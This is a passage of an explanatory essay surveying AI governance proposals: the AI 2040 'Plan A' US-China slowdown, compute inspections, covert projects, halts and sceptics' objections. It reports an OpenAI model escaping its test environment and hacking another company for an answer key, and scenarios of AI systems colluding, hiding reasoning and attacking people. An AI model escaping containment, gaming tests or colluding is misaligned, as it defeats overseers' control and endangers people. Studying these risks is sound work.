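Researchers can study whether the default is good by examining how companies train models and how those models behave, but nobody can find out in advance how a particular committee would vote. The closest thing to a test may be the roughly 25 tabletop exercises that informed *AI 2027*. Harms asked Kokotajlo to compile statistics on how they ended.

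The two chances can't simply be added together, because the more people trust the default, the less likely they are to make the late decision that would protect them if it fails. Kokotajlo and colleagues had spoken to employees of leading AI companies, most of whom did not expect to need a slowdown at all. A committee that shared this confidence would probably explain away the evidence against Agent-4, as the majority does in the disastrous ending.

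Readable reasoning would be a piece of luck that helps on both accounts. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in words in the spring of 2027 and instead pass themselves long strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that the first systems to automate AI research might still think in mostly honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and they say their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Developers would know sooner whether the default was good, and they wouldn't have to give up their best model to get one they could read. A committee would have more than circumstantial evidence to vote on.

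Before writing the slowdown ending, the team tried the hopeful ending they most wanted to write. In it, both countries' projects stop when they find clear evidence of misalignment, and people, not AI systems, negotiate a treaty and then take one to twenty years or more to solve alignment. The team gave it up because they could not make it feel realistic.

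## The view that governments can agree to slow down

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It returns to the treaty ending that the *AI 2027* team gave up on. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI more slowly, and each can check that the other complies. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

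### The deal and the decade after it

By 2028 in the story, several AI releases as alarming as Claude Mythos Preview have convinced American officials that they are losing control of events. AI dominates that year's presidential election. Analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the result as an arms control deal that lets each country take the time it needs without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

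Kokotajlo set out the deal's four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the July 2026 interview in which he also estimated how long alignment would take:

- Buy time. Governments ban the rapid takeoff that automated AI research would otherwise cause, and progress continues at something like its historical pace.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their models, including the designs, the training methods and the alignment techniques. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies do not have to release the trained models themselves.
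- Spread AI widely. Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, which Kokotajlo expects to follow naturally from slower progress and open research.
- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the chips they have added since it began, so that a new race would start from roughly where the old one stopped.

Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can see what it is doing. There is no world regulator. Over a year or two, most other countries with large AI programmes or parts of the chip industry join a body called the Consortium.

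In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. Most of the improvement comes from adding chips. Regulators hold back new algorithms because ideas leak and researchers can't unlearn them. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop at systems that match the best human experts in almost every field. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that these systems would be close enough to current models that current alignment methods, though imperfect, might still work. People keep the systems confined and closely watched until they have good reason to trust them.

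Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment. Researchers first try to make them honest and cooperative, though without a guarantee that they will behave this way in every situation. They then use these more trustworthy systems to look for designs that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. If the research fails, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the story the research succeeds, and around 2040 governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Political leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI system would refuse to launch missiles for a leader attempting a coup. Superintelligence follows soon after. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, the story seems carefully worded to avoid calling this handoff wise.

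Even with the slowdown, life changes extremely fast. Annual economic growth reaches about 85 percent by 2032–33, and governments ration compute to stop the economy from more than doubling each year. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest.

Alexander argues against going slower still because agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and by his count the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He adds that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once a university's computers can train a dangerous system, inspectors will have no hope of finding every machine that could do it. He concludes that the parties have a decade or two to get what they want from the deal. The authors also describe a complete shutdown, Plan S, but consider it less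 stable.

### What the authors assume and what they expect

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says the AI Futures Project wrote a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", partly to help readers tell its hopes from its forecasts. The largest assumption is that the American government will act wisely, and this has to hold for more than a decade, through at least two more presidential elections. Alexander accepts that readers may doubt this. The team answers that trustworthy AI forecasters will show voters and politicians where each policy leads, but he introduces this part of the story as a "pleasant fantasy". Kokotajlo likewise says the team "handwaves" over how other countries negotiate their share of power.

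The authors argue that China could realistically consent. Kokotajlo admits that Chinese leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously now and believe that time is on their side. As long as both are true, he does not expect them to want a deal. But a serious incident could frighten them, or they could realise that superintelligence is only a few years away and that America's larger stock of chips will keep it ahead until then. An enforced tie would be better for China than a race it expected to lose. The gap in chips is large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit), or about an eighth of the world's supply.

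The terms could still prevent a deal. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports that a critic, Yishan, thinks China might accept equality with the United States but not an agreement that made American superiority official. Plan A does preserve an American advantage in compute. Mowshowitz replies that if Yishan is right, there may be no terms that both countries would accept, although many peace treaties contain concessions that looked impossible before they were signed. The terms are fairly generous to China, however. According to Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, China has a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal and, under the plan, more than half as much by 2040.

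Kokotajlo offers Americans who doubt that AI could take control two other reasons to agree to a slowdown. A race could give one president or company head enough power to end American democracy, and other countries might start a war to prevent the United States from dominating them. He thinks the arrangement would look more like the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials in constant contact, than like a signed treaty. The Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project throughout that alliance, so cooperation on this scale does not require much trust.

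### Checking that the other side complies

The agreement has to work even if both governments try to cheat. Inspectors must verify that declared data centres do only what it allows, and that no undeclared data centre is large enough to undermine it.

The two governments start with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers can produce them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check where the chips go.

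Each country then declares the chips it already has, and inspectors compare the declaration with the chip companies' sales records. The biggest data centres would be difficult to leave out, because some use as much electricity as a power station produces. Each country moves its declared chips to licensed sites that the other side can inspect. Inspectors need permission to enter, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that physical inspections could begin immediately, because inspectors need only visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

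The most difficult step is checking what the chips are doing, since chips that answer customers' questions one day could train a forbidden model the next. Thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly to train a large model, while chips that answer questions can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors can therefore tap the network cables and copy the traffic to tell the two uses apart. They can also rerun a random sample of the declared work on separate machines and see whether the results match.

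Much of this equipment would be cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost. Monitoring the much heavier traffic inside is harder, and inspectors would probably have to introduce it in stages. The design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* works with existing AI hardware and could in principle use off-the-shelf parts. Confidential data would stay in the building, and neither country would have to trust the other's chips, but guards and inspectors would have to check that the devices were wired correctly. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions, and that each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1 percent more.

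Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years to prepare. Some of it works badly so far. Inspectors would like to wipe the memory of a rack of chips occasionally, in case somebody is using spare capacity for secret work. In an early test, the company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe one rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might solve this problem, but a government with a lot to gain from cheating would look for other weaknesses.

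### How much a covert project could do

A covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties to an agreement, would have to use chips that inspectors had failed to find. In the authors' main account, large data centres that countries can declare hold about 99 percent of the world's AI compute, which leaves about 1 percent. Alexander gives the hidden share as 1.5 percent. The discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the authors, includes a more precise estimate from their supplement on covert projects. Assuming competent American enforcement, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. According to the post, many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects,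 and they remain quite uncertain.

In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research. From the mid-2030s, the declared projects deliberately stop advancing their AI's capabilities, so the covert project only has to reach superintelligence before they finish their alignment research in about 2040.

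A rough calculation shows why the authors think it would be too slow. According to Davidson, they estimate that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times as fast, so speed grows roughly with compute to the power of 0.7. Suppose takeoff would last a year if it used half of the world's chips. A project with 1.5 percent of the chips has about 33 times fewer, so it would take

33^0.7 ≈ 12 years.

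This is close to Alexander's figure of a little over a decade. By the same method, the project with 500,000 chips would take about 40 years. But the result is sensitive to the starting point. If one company with a fifth of the world's chips could complete takeoff in a year, a project with 1.5 percent would need only about six years and finish in the mid-2030s, just as everyone else was pausing. Stolen algorithms would shorten the time further.

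A covert project would also start in a stronger position if the deal came late. *Additional research for Plan A* expresses fair confidence in an agreement that begins a year before AI systems can fully automate coding, and much more worry about one that begins once takeoff is well under way. By then, a covert project could take AI researchers into hiding.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can disappear in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is more than 3 percent of ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million, and over twice Alexander's hidden share. The same chips would be only a third of 1 percent of the 200 million in the scenario's 2029, but smugglers are unlikely to stop before then.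 Many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and China could declare them if it knew where they were. Kokotajlo worries that it might not know, and so could be unable to prove that the missing chips were not in a secret project, even if both governments wanted a deal. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

All of this assumes that dangerous AI needs many chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch announcement argued that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A would require them to publish it. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances, much as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar. One of the authors replied that Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress,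 because although companies must publish their ideas, regulators decide which ones anyone may use. The author was open to stricter rules if they had political support, but thought that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. Another participant pointed out that under secrecy the American and Chinese governments would both have the algorithm, and each could run it without the other's knowledge.

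A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* made the same worry more concrete. If a human brain performs about as many calculations per second as one H100, a covert project with 1.5 million of these chips could run more than a million brain-like minds, once somebody knew how. The author replied that this was a reason to make progress through chips instead of algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. Another reply, under the LessWrong version of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, said that sudden leaps of this kind have been rare at low levels of compute, and that they would be more worrying if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into discovering them. Plan A may well do that, since under the plan billions of expert-level AI systems are doing research by the late 2030s. They are supposed to be working on alignment, but studying how AI systems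 learn could easily lead them to a better learning method. The reply is therefore convincing for the early 2030s but much less so for the years after the pause.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

A compute overhang is a stock of chips that builds up during a slowdown and would speed up a race if the slowdown ended. Plan A creates a very large one, because it holds back algorithms but lets the number of chips grow. Davidson calculates that the world's compute would increase about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes takeoff five times as fast, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and perhaps a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). A cheater could also adopt, all at once, every algorithm that regulators had published and banned.

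These figures are probably too extreme. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips can't speed up some steps in research. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, nobody can learn from it sooner. But a takeoff lasting two months instead of a year would still be very dangerous, and by the 2030s many more companies and countries would have enough chips to attempt one.

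The authors' remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, a threat to destroy the new chips of both sides if either breaks the deal. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its own in Canada. Either country can then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its homeland, so the destruction is less likely to start a world war. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country in order to keep running. Each country keeps its older chips in cold storage, safe from attack, so that a collapse of the deal would bring back something like the balance that existed before it. Davidson gives the following shares of the world's compute:

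| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Chips in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Davidson doubts that the threat would work. If takeoff lasted only days, inspectors would have to detect cheating almost immediately, while the cheater might have millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. The cheater could also disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, send troops to defend its data centres and copy its best models elsewhere before any attack.

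Even a country that could destroy the cheater's chips in time might choose not to. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back from attacking because the other would retaliate, and the same caution would work against Plan A. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying the American data centres meant losing its own. It would also fall from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. Destroying data centres would not be enough, because chip factories and robots could quickly replace them. China would have to destroy the factories and robots too, and lose its own in return. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies. Davidson notes that Nvidia got export controls on its chips removed, and expects far greater pressure against destruction on this scale.

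Kokotajlo considers it an advantage that both countries have more to lose from ending the deal each year it lasts. The larger potential loss makes cheating less attractive if the threat is believable, but it also makes the threat harder to believe. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically, without human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but only by giving AI systems control over most of the world's industry, possibly years before anyone had shown that they were aligned.

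Davidson would prefer to reverse the plan, so that governments stop the growth of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. This would leave little overhang, and governments could add chips later if they needed to, whereas nobody would want to demolish existing data centres. But better algorithms leak to covert projects and may produce systems whose reasoning people cannot read. A large model that reasons in readable English is probably safer than an equally capable small one that does not.

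*Additional research for Plan A* says that this alternative would be easier to enforce and invites someone to develop it into a full scenario. In the launch discussion, a supporter of limiting compute estimated that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, and one of Plan A's authors ranked it among about five plans that could compete with Plan A. Which version is better depends on whether a covert project or the collapse of the deal is the greater danger, and neither side claims to know. Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China win a later race by sharing American algorithms with it, but he is sympathetic to the plan and thinks AI progress will have to slow down at some point.

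### Whether the politics are naive

Richard Ngo, who advised the authors while they were writing, thinks they misjudged the politics. His critique, "Selective Optimism", argues that AI will disrupt both countries internally well before superintelligence arrives. Republicans and Democrats will each fear that the other side will use AI against them, and the Chinese leadership will fear losing control of its population. Both governments may therefore have domestic reasons to be cautious. Ngo thinks that talk of an inevitable race makes a race more likely, and that a treaty would be more durable if each country had already regulated AI at home. Mowshowitz also dislikes talk of a race, but thinks readers would have dismissed a scenario that ignored how little the two governments trust each other. Larsen replied that people in Washington already talk about a race.

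The two sides have moved closer on domestic regulation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so an American slowdown would slow them too. Regulating first would require less trust at the start, but the American government would have to act before it knew whether China would follow.

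Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, made nine objections, several of them about state power. He argues that network taps and the ability to shut down most training would give governments dangerous tools, and that the inspections would detect breaches of the agreement but not abuses of power. The authors answer that an American president can already take over an AI company or block its products, and that the taps would let the public and foreign governments see what only the US government can see now. This is a reasonable answer about secret abuses, but it is weaker against a government that abuses its power openly, since the public could see the abuse without being able to stop it. In the discussion below their reply, one of the authors accepted that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are today, and that this would be a real disadvantage if it turned out badly.

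Krier also objects that a detailed plan leaves too little room for trial and error, and that forcing companies to publish their methods would destroy their incentive to invent new ones. The authors reply that ten extra years would allow far more trial and error than a race would, and that they want companies to invent fewer new algorithms anyway. Krier mocks their "heavy tax on AI persuasion", which they admit they do not much like either. Some readers thought the authors had treated honest disagreements as misrepresentations. One commenter said Plan A did sound like nationalisation in practice, which the authors deny.

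Krier also doubts that the Chinese state would let the public see what its regulators were doing. Friedman develops this into a more serious objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure quickly, while the United States has stronger courts and more independent experts. In Friedman's view, Plan A gives each country the strengths of both, so that America suddenly directs its industry as China does and China opens itself to auditors as America might.

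The authors can partly answer this. Inspectors need access to data centres and chip factories, not to the whole Chinese government. In the discussion of Krier's critique, one of the authors also said that the plan could work with less than full research transparency. But Friedman points out that even limited inspections would require China to disclose some activity connected with its military.

Other critics objected to particular steps. Kyle Corbitt could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China had chosen Canada because it was an easy target. Mowshowitz did not think winning their acceptance would be especially hard if Canada earned enough from the data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's proposal, complains that the agreement leaves disputes to power politics. The AI Futures Project replied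 that it had debated how much structure to include, and invited critics to design something better. It conceded that countries would have to settle many disputes case by case, but said they would still be better off than without a deal. The lack of structure for settling disputes is a significant gap, because the most detailed sanction in the plan is the destruction of both sides' data centres, and no government would use that over a minor breach.

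Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure whether superintelligence is coming soon. If he were confident that it would arrive in 2030, he would lean towards Plan A. He would still call it naive, but he would call every other option "naive squared". This is a fair point against critics who accept the forecast behind Plan A but assume that a race would turn out well, though it does not make a deal to slow down any more likely.

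Kokotajlo's best evidence that governments might agree comes from about 100 war games his team has run. In a fair number of them, though not most, the American and Chinese players agreed to unplug their data centres until they understood what was happening. They usually did so only after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue, when it was too late.

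## Critics who want a full halt, and critics who see no need to slow down

Plan A makes sense only if alignment is difficult but not too difficult. If it were easy, governments would have no reason to slow down, and if it took fifty years, the deal would probably break down first. A critic known as Topynate made roughly this point, and Mowshowitz agrees in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. Some critics think alignment is far too hard to solve in a decade of research alongside AI systems, and want governments to halt AI development. Others think AI is unlikely to take control, or that people could defend themselves if it tried.

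### Why ten more years might not be enough

Nate Soares of MIRI called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. But he doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks "humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers". He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he expects people to push ahead anyway.

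This could happen on Plan A's own timetable. By the late 2030s, the economy depends on the same AI systems that are doing the alignment research, and governments are waiting for permission to continue. Researchers would probably have several promising methods by then, but any of them might have a flaw that only a superintelligent system would expose. People who could not check the work would have to decide which AI advisers to believe, while nearly everyone hoped for approval to continue.

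Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the first AI systems of human-level ability may be too weak to solve alignment quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to build. The systems would also have to be aligned, or contained well enough that people could get honest work out of them anyway. Scher and colleagues think neither is likely.

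Scott Alexander's answer in Astral Codex Ten relies mainly on containment. The data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the researchers' systems did. These measures might well prevent an escape, but they wouldn't establish whether a theory of alignment is correct. Rival systems might catch each other's mistakes, unless similar training had given them the same blind spots.

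Soares does see one way for Plan A to succeed. The research might produce warning signs clear enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S, the complete shutdown, which he thinks "has a shot".

### The case for stopping

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, including a halt, and rate the risks of each.

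| Scenario | What has to go right | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Governments agree on the danger and can monitor chips, perhaps for decades | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project:** Washington races ahead and takes control of AI worldwide | America keeps its lead, avoids war, aligns its systems and prevents a power grab at home | High | Low | High | High |
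| **Light-Touch:** companies carry on with little regulation | Governments stay out even when AI matters militarily, and defences keep up with openly released models | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Threat of Sabotage:** countries threaten to wreck each other's projects | Rivals can see into each other's projects and damage them, but terrorists can't steal from them | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

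The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and those for a halt seem to assume that governments manage to impose one. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks and admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, because somebody must eventually work out how to proceed safely. But their case for building the off switch does not depend on believing in AI takeover, since governments might want to stop AI development in response to terrorism or a military crisis, and they currently have no reliable way to do so. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher also argues that a plan to race ahead of China leaves only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

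Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those that use more than 10²². The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

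A rough calculation shows why the agreement also has to restrict research. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach the training limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years. But better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year of progress, and in less than a month after three. A single discovery can also do a lot at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

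Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, but see no way to avoid it here. They think governments could enforce a narrow ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Officials could interview these researchers and encourage whistleblowers.

The plan assumes that nearly every country joins or that the others can stop those that refuse. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The plan also assumes that dangerous AI will continue to need thousands of specialised chips, and that leaders will become much more frightened than they were in 2025.

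The agreement also has to begin before anyone trains a system that can do much of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. Coding agents spread rapidly within months, so a government that adopted the plan now would probably need stricter rules.

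### Whether a halt would last

Plan S in *AI 2040* is a similar proposal. Under it, American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's AI projects, existing models stay in use, and research on new algorithms becomes as taboo as human cloning. A co-author wrote in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

The authors did not recommend a halt, mainly because they expect it would break down. According to Friedman, they see about a 48 percent chance that even the Plan A deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If a halt faced the same risk every decade, its chance of lasting thirty years would be 0.52³, or about 14 percent. That may be too pessimistic, because an agreement that has survived ten years is probably sturdier than a new one. The risk of collapse still explains why they want to finish the work within a decade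 or two.

Alexander adds that a long delay is risky even if the agreement holds. Advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and political decay, and the chance that one of these causes a disaster grows with each year of delay. More alignment research reduces the danger from AI, but at some point the other dangers become larger. He thinks this point is decades away, not centuries.

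Supporters of a halt could accept that agreements fail and try to make the failure less dangerous. One commenter in the launch discussion proposed destroying much of the stock of AI chips, along with the chip factories and their equipment, and dispersing the engineers. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, and could revive the deal in the meantime. A staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, made the milder proposal to restrict the supply of chips, with its estimated gain of 15 to 30 years.

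Chips may also be easier to regulate than algorithms. The commenter imagined an American agency of 200 people, 50 of whom joined because they worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. The agency hears that an Indian company's new training method might have made its model subtly smarter. By the time officials begin talks with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, but trusted governments to control factories and machines.

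An *AI 2040* author replied that a covert project would matter more in such a world. With 100,000 hidden chips, it could spend the 2030s improving its algorithms while everyone else learned to live without advanced computing, and by 2040 it might be a few years from automating AI research. The commenter answered that most chips wear out after about five years, that spies would have a more than 70 percent chance of discovering the project, and that even a very capable AI would find few robots and data centres to take over. The author was not sure, but thought the proposal was plausibly at least as good as Plan A.

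A halt is technically less fragile than it first appears. It would be extremely difficult politically, however, because governments would have to deliberately destroy one of the world's most valuable industries. The commenter argued that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the one a halt would cause. Even so, a halt probably needs more political will than Plan A, which its proposers think is unlikely to happen.

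People would also need a good use for the extra decades. Some participants want to raise human intelligence, mostly through genetics, so that smarter people can solve alignment. One of the scenario's authors doubted that this could reach most people in less than about 40 years, and noted that many of those now racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent.

Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, raises a more basic objection by asking what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if AI development had stopped in 2023. Thomas Larsen replied that Plan A pauses development only when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Supporters of a full halt can't give that answer, so they have to argue, as Max Harms does, that existing models already give researchers enough to study.

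### Defences that improve too

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin disputes the assumption that a superintelligent AI could easily dispose of everyone. In the disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AI rapidly gains enormous power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a civilisation with medicine that good would also be much harder to kill. He does not object to slowing down, and writes that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

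The AI in that ending releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly and then kill most people within hours. Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. He estimates that better ventilation and ultraviolet light could cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to immunity by half as much again. Together these would reduce it by a factor of

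4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold reduction in transmission would just about stop it from spreading. Sensors that read the genetic sequences of unfamiliar viruses could also detect a quiet attack early. Buterin reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install lamps and filters.

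He makes a similar argument about computer security. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would do great damage. But if everyone had one, developers would find the flaws before releasing their software, and defenders would win in the long run. To guard against AI persuasion, he suggests that people use AI systems loyal to them to check what more powerful systems tell them. At first, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and a few company staff to have this help.

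Buterin argues that these defences could deter an AI attack without making one harmless. If an attack had a good chance of even partly failing, an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk it. But an AI could also wait until it was confident of winning, like the patient misaligned system that worries Karnofsky. Deterrence would then give people time, but they would still have to use it to find the misalignment.

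Buterin's case also depends on who designs the defences. In *AI 2027*, the strongest American and Chinese systems have joined forces by the time of the attack, and they could supply faulty filters and sensors if people relied on them for the designs. His case therefore requires several AI systems of similar strength that do not collude against people, and police and military forces that the leading AI does not control. Buterin recognises much of this, and he opposes having one company or country win the race and protect everyone else. Scher and colleagues object that defence could win in the long run but come too late, and that a single weapon too difficult to defend against might be enough for a catastrophe.

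### Slow adoption and limited powers

A different group of sceptics doubts that AI will become so powerful so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly without escaping human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and the spread of those products through the economy. In his slides, Narayanan uses large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulations change slowly. High test scores measure progress in methods and are weak evidence of usefulness.

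Narayanan and Kapoor think that superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, is incoherent. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that the labour market may change slowly, but argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

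Slow adoption is also weaker protection against takeover than against unemployment. A hospital may take twenty years to trust an AI system, but an AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready, and hackers don't need a regulator's approval. Kokotajlo complained in his 80,000 Hours interview that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be safer to automate those jobs last.

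Slow adoption would also hurt defenders. Buterin's filters, sensors and secure software protect people only once installed, often in the hospitals and public agencies that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to move slowly. Anyone who relies on both arguments has to assume that dangerous uses of AI spread as slowly as protective ones.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee found *AI 2040* so implausible that he struggled to know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those, like him, who do not. In his view, AI could far outperform human experts and still have to wait for experiments, obtain materials and persuade people to cooperate. Mowshowitz admits he has found no argument that convinces people who share Lee's view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the same impasse, in which two contradictory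 worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks software improving itself is unlikely to cause an explosion in ability, because returns in AI diminish steeply. Mowshowitz replies that neither *AI 2027* nor Plan A relies on software alone, since both also involve a rapid build-up of chips and robots. An AI system also would not have to be omnipotent to take control. In both endings of *AI 2027*, AI systems gain much of their power because people put them in charge of research and robot armies.

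### The first test, in computer security

These sceptics also have an optimistic scenario, though they have not written it out year by year. In it, companies keep improving AI, the rest of society adopts it over decades, and defenders have systems about as good as the attackers'. Computer security in 2026 gave an early indication of whether this is realistic.

Defenders did get a head start, but it was short. In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced the public release of a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. That month, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage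 in finding them was unclear. This is not ideal for defenders, who need to find a flaw before they can repair it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo described a more worrying incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked a separate company to look for an answer key. OpenAI's defences failed even though it presumably had AI at least as capable as the model it was testing.

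This is consistent with Buterin's claim that defenders will win eventually, because he expected attackers to have the advantage at first. But it weakens the idea that slow adoption will keep AI harmless until then. The April head start also depended on one company's decision to hold back a product, which a less careful developer might have released immediately.

In his July 2026 reaction to Plan A, Buterin favoured defences worth having whether or not superintelligence was close. He also suggested that the two camps agree in advance on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a pandemic far worse than usual. If enough of them happened within a set period, people on both sides would become much more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would honour the agreement, because developers have already crossed several supposedly obvious red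 lines.

### Slow displacement

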